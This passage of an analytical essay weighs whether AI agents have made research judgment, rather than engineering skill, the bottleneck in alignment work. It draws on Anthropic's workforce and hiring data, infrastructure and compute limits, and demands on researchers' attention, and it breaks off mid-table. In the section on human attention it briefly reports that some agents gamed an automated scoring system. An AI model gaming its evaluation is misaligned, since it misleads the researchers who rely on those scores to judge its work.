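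Some organisations deliberately keep their staff's skills in practice. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* describes Richard Mitchell's proposal, drawn from aviation and nuclear control, to add "manual gates" to automated work, where people must do the task themselves. An alignment team could ask each researcher to build one experiment a month by hand, or to debug a broken one without help. One Anthropic engineer already does something similar, occasionally solving a problem without Claude even when Claude could easily solve it. Geoffrey Litt, whose talk Willison (2026) summarises, sets a less demanding standard. He thinks people should understand an agent's code well enough to keep contributing ideas about what to do next.

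Several writers recommend that beginners work by hand first. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* advises researchers in every field to carry out their methods without AI until they are competent. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that students reproduce known results and run experiments even when a model has already predicted the outcome correctly. It compares this to teaching arithmetic after the invention of the calculator. BlueDot gives nearly the opposite advice, but only for a 30-hour project, and it accepts that writing all one's own code is sometimes appropriate.

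None of these studies measures whether alignment researchers who delegate implementation choose better or worse problems. The trials tested programmers and students on code, the Claude Code study measured whether sessions succeeded, and the staff study collected opinions. An organisation that trains alignment researchers could learn something useful within a year by having a random half of its newcomers build their first few experiments by hand. It could then compare how well the two groups find bugs planted in some new experiments and predict the results of others. Finding out which group chose better problems would take much longer.

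Until someone runs such a test, the third premise is most plausible for choosing problems, which depends largely on knowing the field and seeing what models do. Researchers can learn these things by reading outputs and making predictions about experiments that agents build. The premise is least plausible for deciding which results to trust, because people have to know how experiments go wrong, and in Shen and Tamkin's trial the group that ran into fewer errors was worse at finding them. Engineering practice therefore still has some value as training, even for people who intend to specialise in judgment. They may need only enough to become competent, since users in the Claude Code study gained most from moving beyond the novice level.

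## What limits the pace of alignment experiments

An alignment project may be waiting for somebody to choose a question or interpret a result, but it may also be waiting for code, a working training system, available chips, or someone to notice that an agent has stopped. Better judgment shortens some of these delays and better engineering shortens others. The fourth premise, that judgment is now the bottleneck, implies that choosing questions and interpreting results cause most of the delay.

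In 2024, coding slowed AI researchers more than planning did. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) draws on interviews with eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities, conducted for Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Six of them stressed the importance of planning and hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest that this work was quick. All eight said that coding and debugging took a lot of time, and even those who had taken on planning and management still did this as a core part of their job. One had spent at least a month building variants of sparse attention, a way to save computation by having a model connect only some parts of its input. That researcher thought an AI system able to do such well-defined tasks would take over 60% of their working time. Another thought it would save hours or days in a project lasting several months.

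Two of the eight participants expected agents to write and run experiments from a description in ordinary language within five years, and it took about two years. A more pessimistic participant had called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% extremely optimistic. But one of their worries still applies: if an agent reports that a method failed, the researcher has to find out whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake.

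### Writing code

In *Running an AI-native engineering org*, Fiona Fung, who directs engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, says that verification, code review and security now slow her team down, while writing code, writing tests and refactoring rarely do any more. Claude checks style, catches bugs and adds tests, and people review changes where their expertise matters, such as those to code that guards against attacks.

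Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that the source of delay keeps shifting. Once Claude had taken over most of the code review, with a person still approving changes, the next problems were keeping the code maintainable and secure. Anthropic addressed each delay with more engineering, much of it done by agents. For maintainability and security, it added automated routines that repeatedly tidy the codebase and scan it for vulnerabilities.

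Fung and Cherny both work on a product that Anthropic sells as a way to write code faster, and their teams have different concerns from a team that runs experiments. An alignment researcher can often skip the security review for a script that nobody will use next month. Verification matters more in research, because a faulty experiment may produce a believable number with no customer complaints to reveal the error.

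Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, has ranked four kinds of software work by how much agents speed them up. Work on web pages and other things users see speeds up most, followed by the systems behind them, then infrastructure, and finally research. In *Coding Agents Accelerate Some Software Tasks More Than Others*, Ng says that agents help researchers write code and keep track of more experiments at once, but that research also involves a lot of other work, such as forming hypotheses and interpreting results. Ng now expects web developers to deliver far faster than a year ago, but has raised expectations of research teams much less.

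The ranking comes from one manager's experience, without measurements. It supports the view that coding no longer limits research, but it doesn't establish that judgment now limits it, because Ng's "other work" also includes running the experiments.

### Infrastructure and large training runs

Infrastructure problems can delay an experiment that is ready to start or stop one before it finishes. For example, the shared testing system may have a queue, a run may crash overnight, or an update may break everyone's jobs at once. Ng rarely trusts agents with important infrastructure decisions, such as how to serve 10,000 active users with 99.99% reliability, which allows less than an hour of failure a year. Good infrastructure often takes a period of testing that faster coding does little to shorten, and a small network fault can be very hard to find.

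Faster coding can also overload the systems that build and test code. Software teams usually run these checks automatically on every proposed change. CircleCI, which sells this service, analysed 28 million such runs. According to an article published by O'Reilly, activity rose by 59%, but the median team merged 7% less code into the main version of its software. Only 70.8% of builds succeeded, the lowest rate in five years. Fung likewise warns that build systems may struggle to keep up with the amount of code agents write.

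What the eight researchers told Epoch AI about their own work doesn't fit the O'Reilly article's conclusion that coding speed never limited software teams, which instead waited for product decisions, reviews and releases. That conclusion may be true of commercial software.

A small example suggests how much time ordinary engineering can recover. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, the developer Juraj Blahunka (2026) reports having agents build features for a phone app overnight, with another agent approving their plans in place of a person. Working on one feature at a time, the agents finished 11 in 14.6 hours. The model was working for only 26% of that time, and the rest went on tests, builds, checks on a simulated phone and idling. After a few changes to the setup, the next run produced twice as many features.

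By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast model would have made the first run only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). The setup changes therefore seem to have helped more than any increase in model speed could have. This was one developer's app, and the features in the second run may have been easier. But an alignment team whose agents wait for a slow grading program or a long software installation has the same kind of problem, which a better research question won't solve.

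How long infrastructure will need human engineers is less certain. The two-hour diagnosis of Anthropic's crashed training jobs and the 800 fixes Claude made in a single month are some evidence against Ng's doubts. But success was easy to recognize with those faults, while Ng is mostly concerned with design choices, and a bad one may cause no trouble until the system is under load.

### Computing power

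A project can also wait because no chips are free, or because the experiment takes a long time on the chips it has. *Could advanced AI accelerate the pace of AI progress* describes interviews in which five researchers from leading AI companies considered what would happen if a company replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The company would then have 900 times as much mental labour. The paper concludes that the supply of chips for experiments would probably become the bottleneck, although so much labour could probably also get considerably more insight out of the experiments.

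Those researchers were discussing how to make models more capable, which often takes large training runs. Alignment experiments vary much more in size. In the 2023 sycophancy project, training the largest model took 3,072 chip-hours, 144 times as many as training the smallest. The automated researchers of August 2026 trained a model for each attempt in half an hour on one chip, so a team with a modest budget could afford many attempts.

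A shortage of chips can also weaken an experiment without visibly delaying it. For example, Chen and colleagues' check on instruction-following could miss a moderate loss in that ability, but a larger check would have slowed every evaluation.

Engineering skill and research judgment both let a group evaluate more ideas with the same chips. Suppose a group has 1,000 chip-hours a month and a full test of an idea takes 100, so it can test ten ideas. An engineer who makes the code twice as fast raises that to 20. A scientist might instead design a quick trial that takes five chip-hours and eliminates half the ideas. The group could then run the trial on 18 ideas for 90 chip-hours and fully test the remaining nine for 900. With both improvements, it could evaluate 36 ideas.

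In this example, the faster code and the quick trial are worth about the same. The trial is worth less if it also eliminates good ideas, and it takes research judgment to know whether it does. But agents can supply some of this judgment too. In the April study, they designed their own small trials once the team stopped imposing a fixed workflow.

### Human attention

In Anthropic's study of its own workforce, Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents produce. They support this with one figure on how long agents wait and another on how much they write.

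In interactive sessions, agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person's input, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, whose title quotes an employee.

The other figure is the time a person would need to read everything their agents write in a week. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives this figure for several departments.

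| Department | Time to read one week's agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

Wilmers and colleagues estimated reading time from the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time) in the output of interactive sessions, rather than timing readers. They counted each token as 0.75 words and assumed that people read 250 words a minute. On these assumptions, 424 hours of reading a week is 424 × 60 × 250 = 6.36 million words, or about 8.5 million tokens. A week has only 168 hours, so one person could not read it all at that speed.

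Nobody would want to read everything an agent writes, since much of it is likely to be code, or intermediate steps that stop mattering once the task is done. But 250 words a minute is a speed for easy prose, and checking code or a statistical analysis takes far longer. Even at that speed, a researcher who spent ten hours a week reading would get through about 2.4% of the output. Researchers therefore can't supervise agents by reading everything, though this calculation doesn't show how much reading the work requires.

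#### What an idle agent costs

The 80% figure is hard to interpret because agents can wait that much whether or not the researcher is fully occupied. Suppose a researcher runs six agents, each of which works for six minutes and then needs five minutes of the researcher's time. The researcher returns to each agent every 30 minutes, so each one works for six minutes and waits for 24, or 80% of the time. The researcher is fully occupied, and a seventh agent would add nothing. But a single agent would also wait 80% of the time if its researcher kept leaving it for 24 minutes to attend meetings.

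Hochstein points out that Wilmers and colleagues don't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Unlike an idle chip, an agent waiting for an answer costs very little. The wait delays the project only if the project needs the agent's next piece of work, so some of the 80% may be harmless.

Researchers probably feel the shortage more than other staff. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that agents worked 19 hours for each human hour in the research organisation, compared with six across the company. In a 40-hour week, that is 760 hours of agent work for one person to direct. The ratio includes the hours of every helper that an agent starts and is based on employees working exactly 40 hours a week. It excludes only waits of more than 30 minutes, so some shorter waits may have counted as work. These choices could make the ratio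 too high, but it would still be large after a generous correction.

#### Judgment or engineering

Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call meta-work, which is managing agents instead of doing the task itself. It includes writing reusable instructions, planning and reviewing other agents' work, and building dashboards that show agents' activity. Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10% to 22%, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. These figures are rough because an automatic classifier produced them from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats, and they count sessions, not hours. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) reports that in an April survey, 20% of employees' answers to an open question about daily work described a shift from doing the work to managing Claude.

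Hochstein says meta-work is usually called management. Some of it does resemble a manager's job, such as writing specifications and performance reviews for agents, but several of the examples are programs. One is an agent that sorts requests from other agents. An engineer had complained that agents ask for help as urgently with trivial problems as with serious ones. This is a fault in how the tools communicate, and an engineer can reduce it for the whole team.

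Better tools can help a researcher find many more errors. Suppose a team runs 200 experiments a week, ten of them contain a silent error, and a researcher has time to examine 20 closely. If the researcher picks 20 at random, they will find one of the errors on average. If an automatic check flags eight of the faulty experiments along with 12 sound ones, the researcher can examine all 20 and find eight errors.

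An agent could write the check in an afternoon, but somebody has to tell it what to look for, such as answers that the grading program has cut off or conversations missing the marker that opens the user's turn. People learn about such faults mainly by running experiments, so this knowledge is part of engineering skill. Deciding whether a flagged result is an error or a discovery takes research judgment as well as engineering skill.

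Chen and colleagues used their attention well by concentrating it on the tests. They had three to five benchmarks for each of ten failures, so they had 30 to 50 tests to approve. At about 25 questions and 25 responses per test, they read roughly 1,500 to 2,500 short texts. They then didn't have to read the work behind each of the 150 or so methods that agents tried for most of the failures. They needed judgment to see that the tests deserved this attention, and engineering to build a scoring system that made most other reading unnecessary. Some agents gamed the scoring, so the researchers still had to check some of the agents' work.

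Some evidence suggests that people can safely read less of the ordinary code that agents write. Wilmers and colleagues compared agent-written and handwritten code that the same person had committed in the same month and the same part of the codebase. PyTorchKR reports that people later deleted or reversed the two kinds equally often. The comparison can't show whether agents' experiments are equally reliable, because researchers seldom go back to a script after it has produced its result and may leave a faulty one unchanged.

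Attention is therefore a bottleneck that both research judgment and engineering skill can relieve. A researcher with good judgment can decide faster about their own experiments. An engineer who builds a good monitoring tool saves time for everyone who uses it, but the tool works only if it draws attention to the right things. The measurements at Anthropic support the claim that people are the bottleneck, which is weaker than the claim that their research judgment is.

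### Choice of problem

Any study of how researchers spend their time can easily miss the time lost to poor judgment, because a bad choice of problem seldom leaves them waiting. If a researcher spends two months on a poor question, a record of those months would list coding, debugging and running experiments. People might recognize only afterwards that a mistake on the first day had wasted both months. Epoch AI's interviews, where choosing a hypothesis looked quick, have the same limitation.

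For the same reason, the fourth premise needs a broader reading of "pace" than how quickly a team completes experiments. Choosing a problem almost never limits that speed, but it could limit how quickly the team learns something important, even when the choice takes an hour.

When implementation is quick, less also depends on the first choice of what to build. Fung's team once wrote a six-month plan that was out of date by the third month. It now plans less in advance, builds prototypes, has colleagues at Anthropic try them, and acts on their feedback. Testing prototypes replaces some of the judgment about what to build. An alignment team can build prototypes too, but it is harder for it to get comparable feedback. People who try a new feature know within a day whether they like it, but nobody can tell a research team that its work will prevent a failure in a model that doesn't exist yet.

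Evidence from inside Anthropic is mixed on whether deciding what to do has become the bottleneck. Hochstein notes that engineers now outnumber product managers there 17 to one and that the ratio is still rising. If decisions were the bottleneck, the company might be expected to employ more people whose job is to make them. However, engineers may be making more of those decisions themselves. Technical staff who don't manage anyone spend 16% more time in meetings than before, and Wilmers and colleagues suspect this is because strategic questions take more conversation between people. But the company has also tripled in size in a year, which would increase meeting time anyway.

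These figures describe a company that develops products as well as doing research. For alignment teams, the clearest sign is that Anthropic already has more ideas and tools than it can pursue. A team in that position may well be held back by a shortage of people who can tell which ideas to drop.

### How the bottleneck differs between organisations

Alignment groups have published little about what delays their projects, so a comparison between settings has to rely partly on evidence from related work.

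An alignment team at a frontier lab can use training systems, testing tools and large supplies of chips that other teams maintain. Its researchers can start many agents at once, so they probably run out of attention first. Judgment is worth the most here because the company has already paid for much of the engineering that a researcher elsewhere would have to do. The team also depends heavily on the engineers who keep the shared systems running, since a fault in those systems can stop every project.

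Before a small nonprofit without shared infrastructure can compare two training methods, it has to rent chips, arrange storage and write the system that launches and records each run. Agents can do much of this, but a researcher who has never run such a system may not notice what is missing until a week of results has disappeared. A Harvard Business School experiment described in the O'Reilly article suggests why. When 78 workers used AI for tasks outside their expertise, it helped everyone equally with brainstorming, but people whose skills were far from the task did 13% worse than experts when carrying it out. If research engineering is similar, one good engineer could help a small nonprofit more than another person with ideas.

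METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) is one of the few analyses of how agents affect technical work at a nonprofit. An AI model read a month of Claude Code transcripts from seven of METR's technical staff and estimated how long an experienced software engineer would have needed for each task. METR warns that this method probably overstates the total gain, because the transcripts leave out work done without AI and staff tend to be faster than the average engineer at the tasks they specialise in. METR had also checked the model's estimates against only 34 tasks with known times.

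Speedup estimates based on transcripts of work with agents leave out the researcher's other work, so they can greatly overstate how much faster a project moves. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week with agents on tasks that would otherwise take 60, and another 20 hours reading, planning and talking to colleagues. The speedup measured from the transcripts is threefold. Without agents, the same week's work would take 80 hours instead of 40, so the real speedup is twofold. The gap between the two figures grows as the researcher spends a larger share of the week away from the agents.

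University researchers complain less than one might expect about computing power limiting their work. AIhub interviewed researchers who had surveyed AI academics before coding agents existed. Their survey found that people without many chips had already moved into subfields and projects that need fewer of them. Because they were not waiting for chips, they did not feel held back, although more chips might have let them work on problems that were out of reach.

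An academic alignment group that studies small open models can now use agents to build experiments easily, and can run many of them on one chip. But it can't easily find out whether a result also holds for a much larger model. Anthropic tried one of its agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 and saw no clear improvement, while a university group with the same promising result on a small model might not have been able to run that test. Academic researchers therefore need good judgment about which questions they can answer with a small model. They also benefit from engineering that makes each chip do more, because it lets them test their conclusions on somewhat larger models.

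## What frontier labs changed in technical hiring

If agents have made implementation easy and left judgment scarce, the companies that use agents most should already care less about how well applicants build things and more about how well they decide what to build. If engineering as a whole has lost value relative to research, these companies should also be hiring fewer engineers for each scientist. Anthropic's evidence about its own hiring supports the first prediction, but it doesn't show a shift from engineers to scientists.

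### Anthropic's record of its own hiring

Wilmers and colleagues measured how long agents wait for people, and in the same study examined whom Anthropic hires. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) lists their sources: personnel records, logs of agents' activity, calendars, Slack messages, and the scorecards that hiring managers fill in after interviews. The researchers also interviewed 17 employees about how their jobs had changed.

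Token Runner quotes personnel records showing that junior people now make up a much smaller share of technical hiring than in early 2025.

| Measure | Before | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior share of technical hires | 27% | 9% |
| Junior share of technical staff | 21% | 14% |
| Technical share of all staff | 61% | 56% |

The junior share of new hires is a better guide to what the company wants than the junior share of existing staff, which also falls whenever a junior employee is promoted.

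Job advertisements for junior roles fell especially sharply after December 2025. In January 2026, people on the core technical teams began talking about needing fewer juniors, and by April the engineering and research teams had given junior roles lower priority. Claude had still needed a lot of supervision in August 2025, when more than half of the engineers and researchers surveyed by Anthropic said they could fully delegate at most 20% of their work to it.

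Anthropic hired more technical people than before as its total staff tripled in a year. If the company grew from 100 people to 300 while the technical share fell from 61% to 56%, technical staff rose from 61 to 168. Juniors among them nearly doubled, from about 13 to 24, while more senior technical staff tripled. The junior shares go back more than a year, to early 2025, when the company was presumably smaller still, so both groups probably grew more than this.

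The number of junior people hired each month may not have fallen either. A company that hires 100 technical people in one month, 27% of them junior, and 300 in a later month, 9% of them junior, hires 27 juniors each time. Anthropic's junior percentages therefore show that the extra hiring went overwhelmingly to experienced people. They don't show whether junior applicants had fewer openings, though the drop in advertisements suggests they did.

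The falling technical share also has more than one possible explanation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Anthropic attributes it partly to the normal growth of business departments as a company expands and partly to coding tools that let non-technical staff write their own software. Only the coding tools would reduce the need for engineers. Token Runner quotes the study's finding that intensive hiring in sales, finance and recruiting outpaced technical hiring, but a company winning many new customers would have needed those people with or without coding tools.

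### What managers look for

Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers increasingly emphasise autonomy and judgment relative to technical domain expertise and implementation, which is roughly what we would expect if engineering skill were losing value relative to research judgment. In an April 2026 survey, most managers also said AI had led them to hire for different skills. Around a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering said they were hiring less because of AI.

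"Hiring less" presumably means that managers hired fewer people than they would have without AI, since the technical teams were still growing. Most managers didn't report hiring less. The share who did was higher in machine learning, where the work is closer to research, which suggests that the effect goes beyond ordinary product code. But the survey doesn't show whether those managers would otherwise have hired engineers or scientists.

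The change was most abrupt for performance engineers, who make programs run faster on particular chips. Hochstein quotes an interviewee who said AI had helped these engineers so much that "it basically overnight changed what we were looking for". This work was never junior, and the people Anthropic had hired for it included engineers who set up one of its large clusters of chips.

In early 2024, Anthropic began giving applicants for an engineering job a take-home test in which they sped up code for a simulated AI chip. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), by the test's designer, Tristan Hume, reports that more than 1,000 people completed it and dozens of them now work at the company. Claude Opus 4 then did better than most applicants in the same amount of time, and Hume has had to redesign the test as new models have appeared.

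Speeding up code under time pressure therefore became a much less useful test for telling applicants apart. The skill probably became less valuable on the job too, since by April 2026 Claude could speed up training code far more than a skilled person could in half a day. But Hume was working on a better test in January 2026, so Anthropic presumably still needed performance engineers. Some of their value must come from skills the exercise didn't test, perhaps knowing which part of a training system is worth speeding up.

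Anthropic's managers now seem to care less about domain expertise, although users who knew their task well got better results in Anthropic's study of Claude Code. These findings are compatible because the benefit came mostly from knowing more than a novice, and few applicants who reach an interview at Anthropic are likely to be novices. When two candidates both know the subject, a manager may reasonably choose between them on other grounds.

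Managers may also use "judgment" loosely. When they interview an engineer, they may mean the ability to tell whether a design will survive heavy use or when to reject an agent's change, which are both engineering skills. Autonomy likewise means working toward a goal when nobody has specified the steps. The scorecards are therefore better evidence that people in each job are doing less of the work themselves and directing more of it than that labs are shifting from engineering to research.

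It is unclear how well interviewers can measure judgment and autonomy. Hochstein suspects that Anthropic has no separate interview for either and infers both from the usual coding and system-design interviews. If that is right, applicants still have to show engineering skill to get credit for judgment. If people throughout the company keep saying that judgment matters most, managers may start writing the word on scorecards without choosing different applicants. A study could compare new hires' judgment scores with their performance over the next year or two.

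### Senior engineers are still engineers

A company can shift its hiring from junior to senior staff without shifting from engineers to scientists. People who cite Anthropic's figures as evidence that engineering is losing value often treat the fall in junior hiring as proof of both shifts.

In the invented example below, a company makes 100 technical hires in each period. The junior share falls exactly as it did at Anthropic, but the ratio of engineers to scientists stays the same.

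| | Early 2025 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior engineers | 22 | 7 |
| Senior engineers | 58 | 73 |
| Junior scientists | 5 | 2 |
| Senior scientists | 15 | 18 |
| Junior share | 27% | 9% |
| Engineers' share | 80% | 80% |

This company wants senior engineers more than it used to, but the fall in its junior share isn't enough to show that. Another company's junior share could fall by the same amount while it replaced most of its engineers with scientists.

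In Autor and Thompson's model, AI takes over the hardest work of junior engineers but only the routine work of senior ones, so we would expect to see the first company. Hochstein reads Anthropic's hiring in much the same way. He thinks the company has concluded that agents can do the well-defined tasks juniors used to get, but doesn't yet trust them to work with a senior engineer's judgment or independence.

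There is less evidence on how the mix of roles has changed. Anthropic's rising ratio of engineers to product managers doesn't suggest that the company is turning away from engineers, but it doesn't compare engineers with scientists. Counting job titles might not give a clear comparison either, because Anthropic has advertised some alignment posts for a "Research Engineer / Scientist". Changes in the hiring scorecards for each kind of post would be more informative. If managers now gave less weight to implementation even when hiring people to run training systems, that would be much stronger evidence that engineering skill had lost value.

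### Experience and the coding interview

Anthropic's Jack Clark told the magazine Reason that the company was hiring more people with a lot of experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, but Claude now provides the extra labour. Clark expects the same change to hit the wider economy hard.

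The headline overstates the evidence, since about one in eleven of Anthropic's technical hires is still junior. Clark's reasoning is still sound, though incomplete. If a researcher with good ideas can test ten of them instead of one, the difference between good and mediocre ideas matters more. But he mentions intuition and experience together, and in some kinds of work a person may have one without the other.

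Felix Rieseberg, a hiring manager at Anthropic, thinks experience now matters less. In October 2026 he stopped giving applicants coding interviews. He writes in *Hunger beats tenure* (Rieseberg, 2026) that small coding problems used to be a weak but useful predictor of success on his teams. Claude is now better at them, and he finds that the highest achievers succeed whether or not they are good at such tests. He has seen relatively new engineers overtake colleagues who are probably better coders and have been around much longer.

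Claude's ability to solve the interview problems makes the interview less informative, but it doesn't show that coding skill has stopped mattering. Rieseberg's observation about his most successful colleagues is more relevant, but he had only just dropped the interview, so most of the people he was comparing had probably passed one. Among people who can all code well, small differences in coding may matter little, even if someone who couldn't code at all would struggle. Similarly, height may not predict success among professional basketball players, although it helps a great deal in becoming one.

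Rieseberg thinks newcomers succeed because they don't know what everyone else considers impossible. When he interviewed at the software company Notion, he had to design a way for its product to work offline. His interviewers considered it a trick question, partly because they believed the chief executive would never accept downloading single pages. Nobody had checked, and when Rieseberg asked, the chief executive didn't object. He advises junior engineers to find out what their company is trying to achieve, pick one ambitious idea that would help, and build a working prototype over a weekend. Before agents, they would have needed enough standing to persuade others to build it for them.

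Rieseberg is describing the ability to direct work, and he credits it to people with little experience. A senior engineer in Anthropic's 2025 interviews had already noticed that AI tools made junior colleagues bolder about which projects they took on. If Rieseberg is right, managers who judge candidates' judgment by their seniority will reject some of the people they want.

Clark and Rieseberg may disagree less than they seem to. Rieseberg has led engineering on the Claude.ai app and the desktop version of Claude Code, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews* (2026). A product engineer soon learns from users whether an idea is good, so a newcomer can try several and keep the one that works. Clark was talking about researchers, who get much slower feedback and can't make up for inexperience so easily.

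Katelyn Lesse, who leads platform engineering at Anthropic, said in a November 2026 podcast that her team was trying out coding interviews in which applicants review an agent's code or use an agent to build a system, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI时代靠什么升职？* (2026). The team had noticed that some applicants did very well in the rest of the interview but badly at writing code by hand, and it no longer wanted to lose them.

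Lesse's team has also stopped treating long projects as a sign that an engineer deserves promotion, because work that once took years now takes months. It looks instead at results such as faster responses and fewer outages. She says these results depend less on writing code and increasingly on keeping colleagues and agents working towards the same goal. But preventing outages and spotting flaws in an agent's code take a good deal of engineering skill. Her changes suggest that writing code by hand has lost value, while reviewing code and designing systems have kept theirs.

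### A company about to sell shares

The Guardian asked outside researchers about the employment study, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) summarises their replies. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, questioned why Anthropic had published the study at all and thought it reflected the perspective of "a company that wants to sell shares". He also objected that no outside auditor had assessed the findings. The study appeared on 16 October 2026, when the Guardian expected Anthropic to go public as early as November. By 28 November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion.

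Anthropic has a motive to say that it needs fewer juniors because of Claude. The claim advertises the product, and investors would like to hear that Claude makes each employee more productive. This gives readers a reason to be careful with the study's predictions for other employers and its choice of what to measure.

It casts less doubt on the simple counts. Anthropic would gain little from inventing a fall in junior hiring that former employees and rejected applicants could contradict, and outsiders could check the drop in job advertisements against archived copies of its careers page. Posada's complaint about auditing is more serious for the scorecards, because nobody outside the company can see them and somebody had to decide which comments counted as "judgment" and which as "implementation".

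Wilmers and colleagues also include points that are unflattering to Anthropic. They warn that more code isn't necessarily better code, and they write that none of the company's measures to protect its staff, such as share ownership and moving people to new roles, directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring. Fortune (2026) reported in July that one of the four, Peter McCrory, had concluded earlier in the year that AI had not yet had a significant effect on the American labour market. His conclusion was in tension with warnings from Anthropic's chief executive about lasting job losses. This is some evidence that the company's economists don't simply repeat its leaders' views, though a finding that AI isn't destroying jobs is also unlikely to hurt its business.

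### Other reasons to hire senior people

A company that triples in size within a year has reasons to prefer experienced people even without AI. New employees get less help when most of their colleagues are new too, so managers will look for people who can work independently. This could explain both the fall in junior hiring and the new emphasis on autonomy.

Anthropic also has so many applicants that it can ask for experience simply because it is available. *State of the software engineering job market in 2026, part 2* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together accounted for 51% of all coaching requests at interviewing.io, a service that helps people prepare for technical interviews. The service only began offering coaching for the frontier labs in 2026, so the figure can't show how quickly interest grew.

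Rapid growth doesn't explain everything, however. It gives managers no reason to care less about implementation, and it doesn't explain why what they wanted from performance engineers changed so suddenly. Wilmers and colleagues also found that junior staff numbers grew more slowly in jobs where people used Claude for more complex work. Growth alone wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, unless those jobs also had the fastest-growing teams or the scarcest supervision.

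The study has no comparison for hiring as good as its comparison for output. To estimate how agents affect the amount of code people write, the study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, PyTorchKR reports. For hiring, the ideal comparison would be a second Anthropic that grew just as fast without agents.

Morgan Frank, a researcher at Case Western Reserve University, told the Guardian that jobs exposed to AI were already getting worse before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He pointed to companies undoing their pandemic hiring and to "AI-washing", in which managers blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. He was speaking about the whole labour market. AI-washing is a poor explanation for Anthropic, which had no layoffs to excuse, but its managers could still have credited AI with a preference for senior people they would have had anyway.

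Figures from the investment firm SignalFire support Frank's point about timing. SignalFire (2025) found that large technology companies were hiring over 50% fewer new graduates than in 2019. A year later, the fall had reached about 65% at 12 companies including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, according to Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026). If the two groups of companies are roughly the same, then for every 100 new graduates they hired in 2019, they were hiring fewer than 50 by the first report and about 35 by the second. Most of the decline therefore came before coding agents could do much of a junior programmer's job. Agents might explain some of the later drop, which was up to 30% of the hiring that remained.

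In SignalFire's 2025 report, new graduates made up 7% of hires at large technology companies and less than 6% at startups. "Junior" and "new graduate" don't mean quite the same thing, but by comparison Anthropic's junior share of 27% in early 2025 looks unusually high, and its later 9% looks ordinary. The drop may partly reflect Anthropic becoming more like other companies. Its timing still points to AI as a cause, because it came as agents were rapidly improving, several years after most other companies had cut back.

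### Beyond Anthropic

Evidence from a single company can't establish a trend, and Anthropic isn't typical. It builds the agents its staff use, gets new models before anyone else, and has employees who are unusually willing to reorganise their work around them. Wilmers and colleagues see this as a strength, because Anthropic could show early what other employers will do later. That is plausible for companies that do similar work, but less so for a company without the money to run agents at this scale or the reputation to attract so many senior engineers.

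Anthropic has since interviewed employees and managers at 58 American companies. Two-thirds of the companies had hired fewer people because of AI, but only two had abolished jobs and laid people off because of automation, according to APPSO's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). Nine had cut back on outside contractors for work such as software development, customer service and law. One startup said it would need four times as many staff without AI. These findings make it less likely that the change at Anthropic is limited to that company. But Anthropic again did the research itself, and the companies range from law firms to old manufacturers, so their hiring is little evidence of how a research lab weighs engineers against scientists.

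Evidence about OpenAI and Google DeepMind is more indirect. The number of people who want to work at OpenAI doesn't show whom it hires. SignalFire's group of large companies includes Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but the figures combine 12 companies, most of whose engineers don't work on frontier models. Neither source would show whether either lab had started hiring many more scientists per engineer.

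Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "shortsighted" to give software work to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Hochstein has the same worry, since senior engineers have to start as junior ones. A company can avoid the problem by hiring people trained elsewhere, but this stops working if most companies do it. Some law firms in Anthropic's interviews have kept training beginners even though AI now writes some first drafts of legal documents. Junior lawyers review these drafts alongside senior lawyers, so they still learn what a good draft looks like.

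## Research engineers and research scientists in alignment teams

Anthropic's hiring figures combine alignment researchers with the people who build its products, and don't count engineers and scientists separately. Alignment employers have also described their needs in interviews and job advertisements, which are less exact than personnel records but deal specifically with alignment teams. Some date from before AI agents could run an experiment.

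### What alignment employers wanted in 2024

*Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones et al., 2024) distinguishes three types of researcher. It draws on interviews MATS conducted in the winter and spring of 2024 with 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and other experts in AI safety.

Connectors link theories about AI risk to experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of models on human feedback, is one example. Iterators run many experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. The main example is Ethan Perez, who gives a lot of weight to speed when he judges collaborators. Amplifiers know enough to do research themselves but contribute most by managing people and projects.

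These types don't correspond to the two job titles. An iterator could be a research engineer or a research scientist, and the best iterators combine engineering skill with research judgment. Nanda and Olah, who have written at length about research taste, also count as iterators.

| Employer or funder | Most wanted | Next |
|---|---|---|
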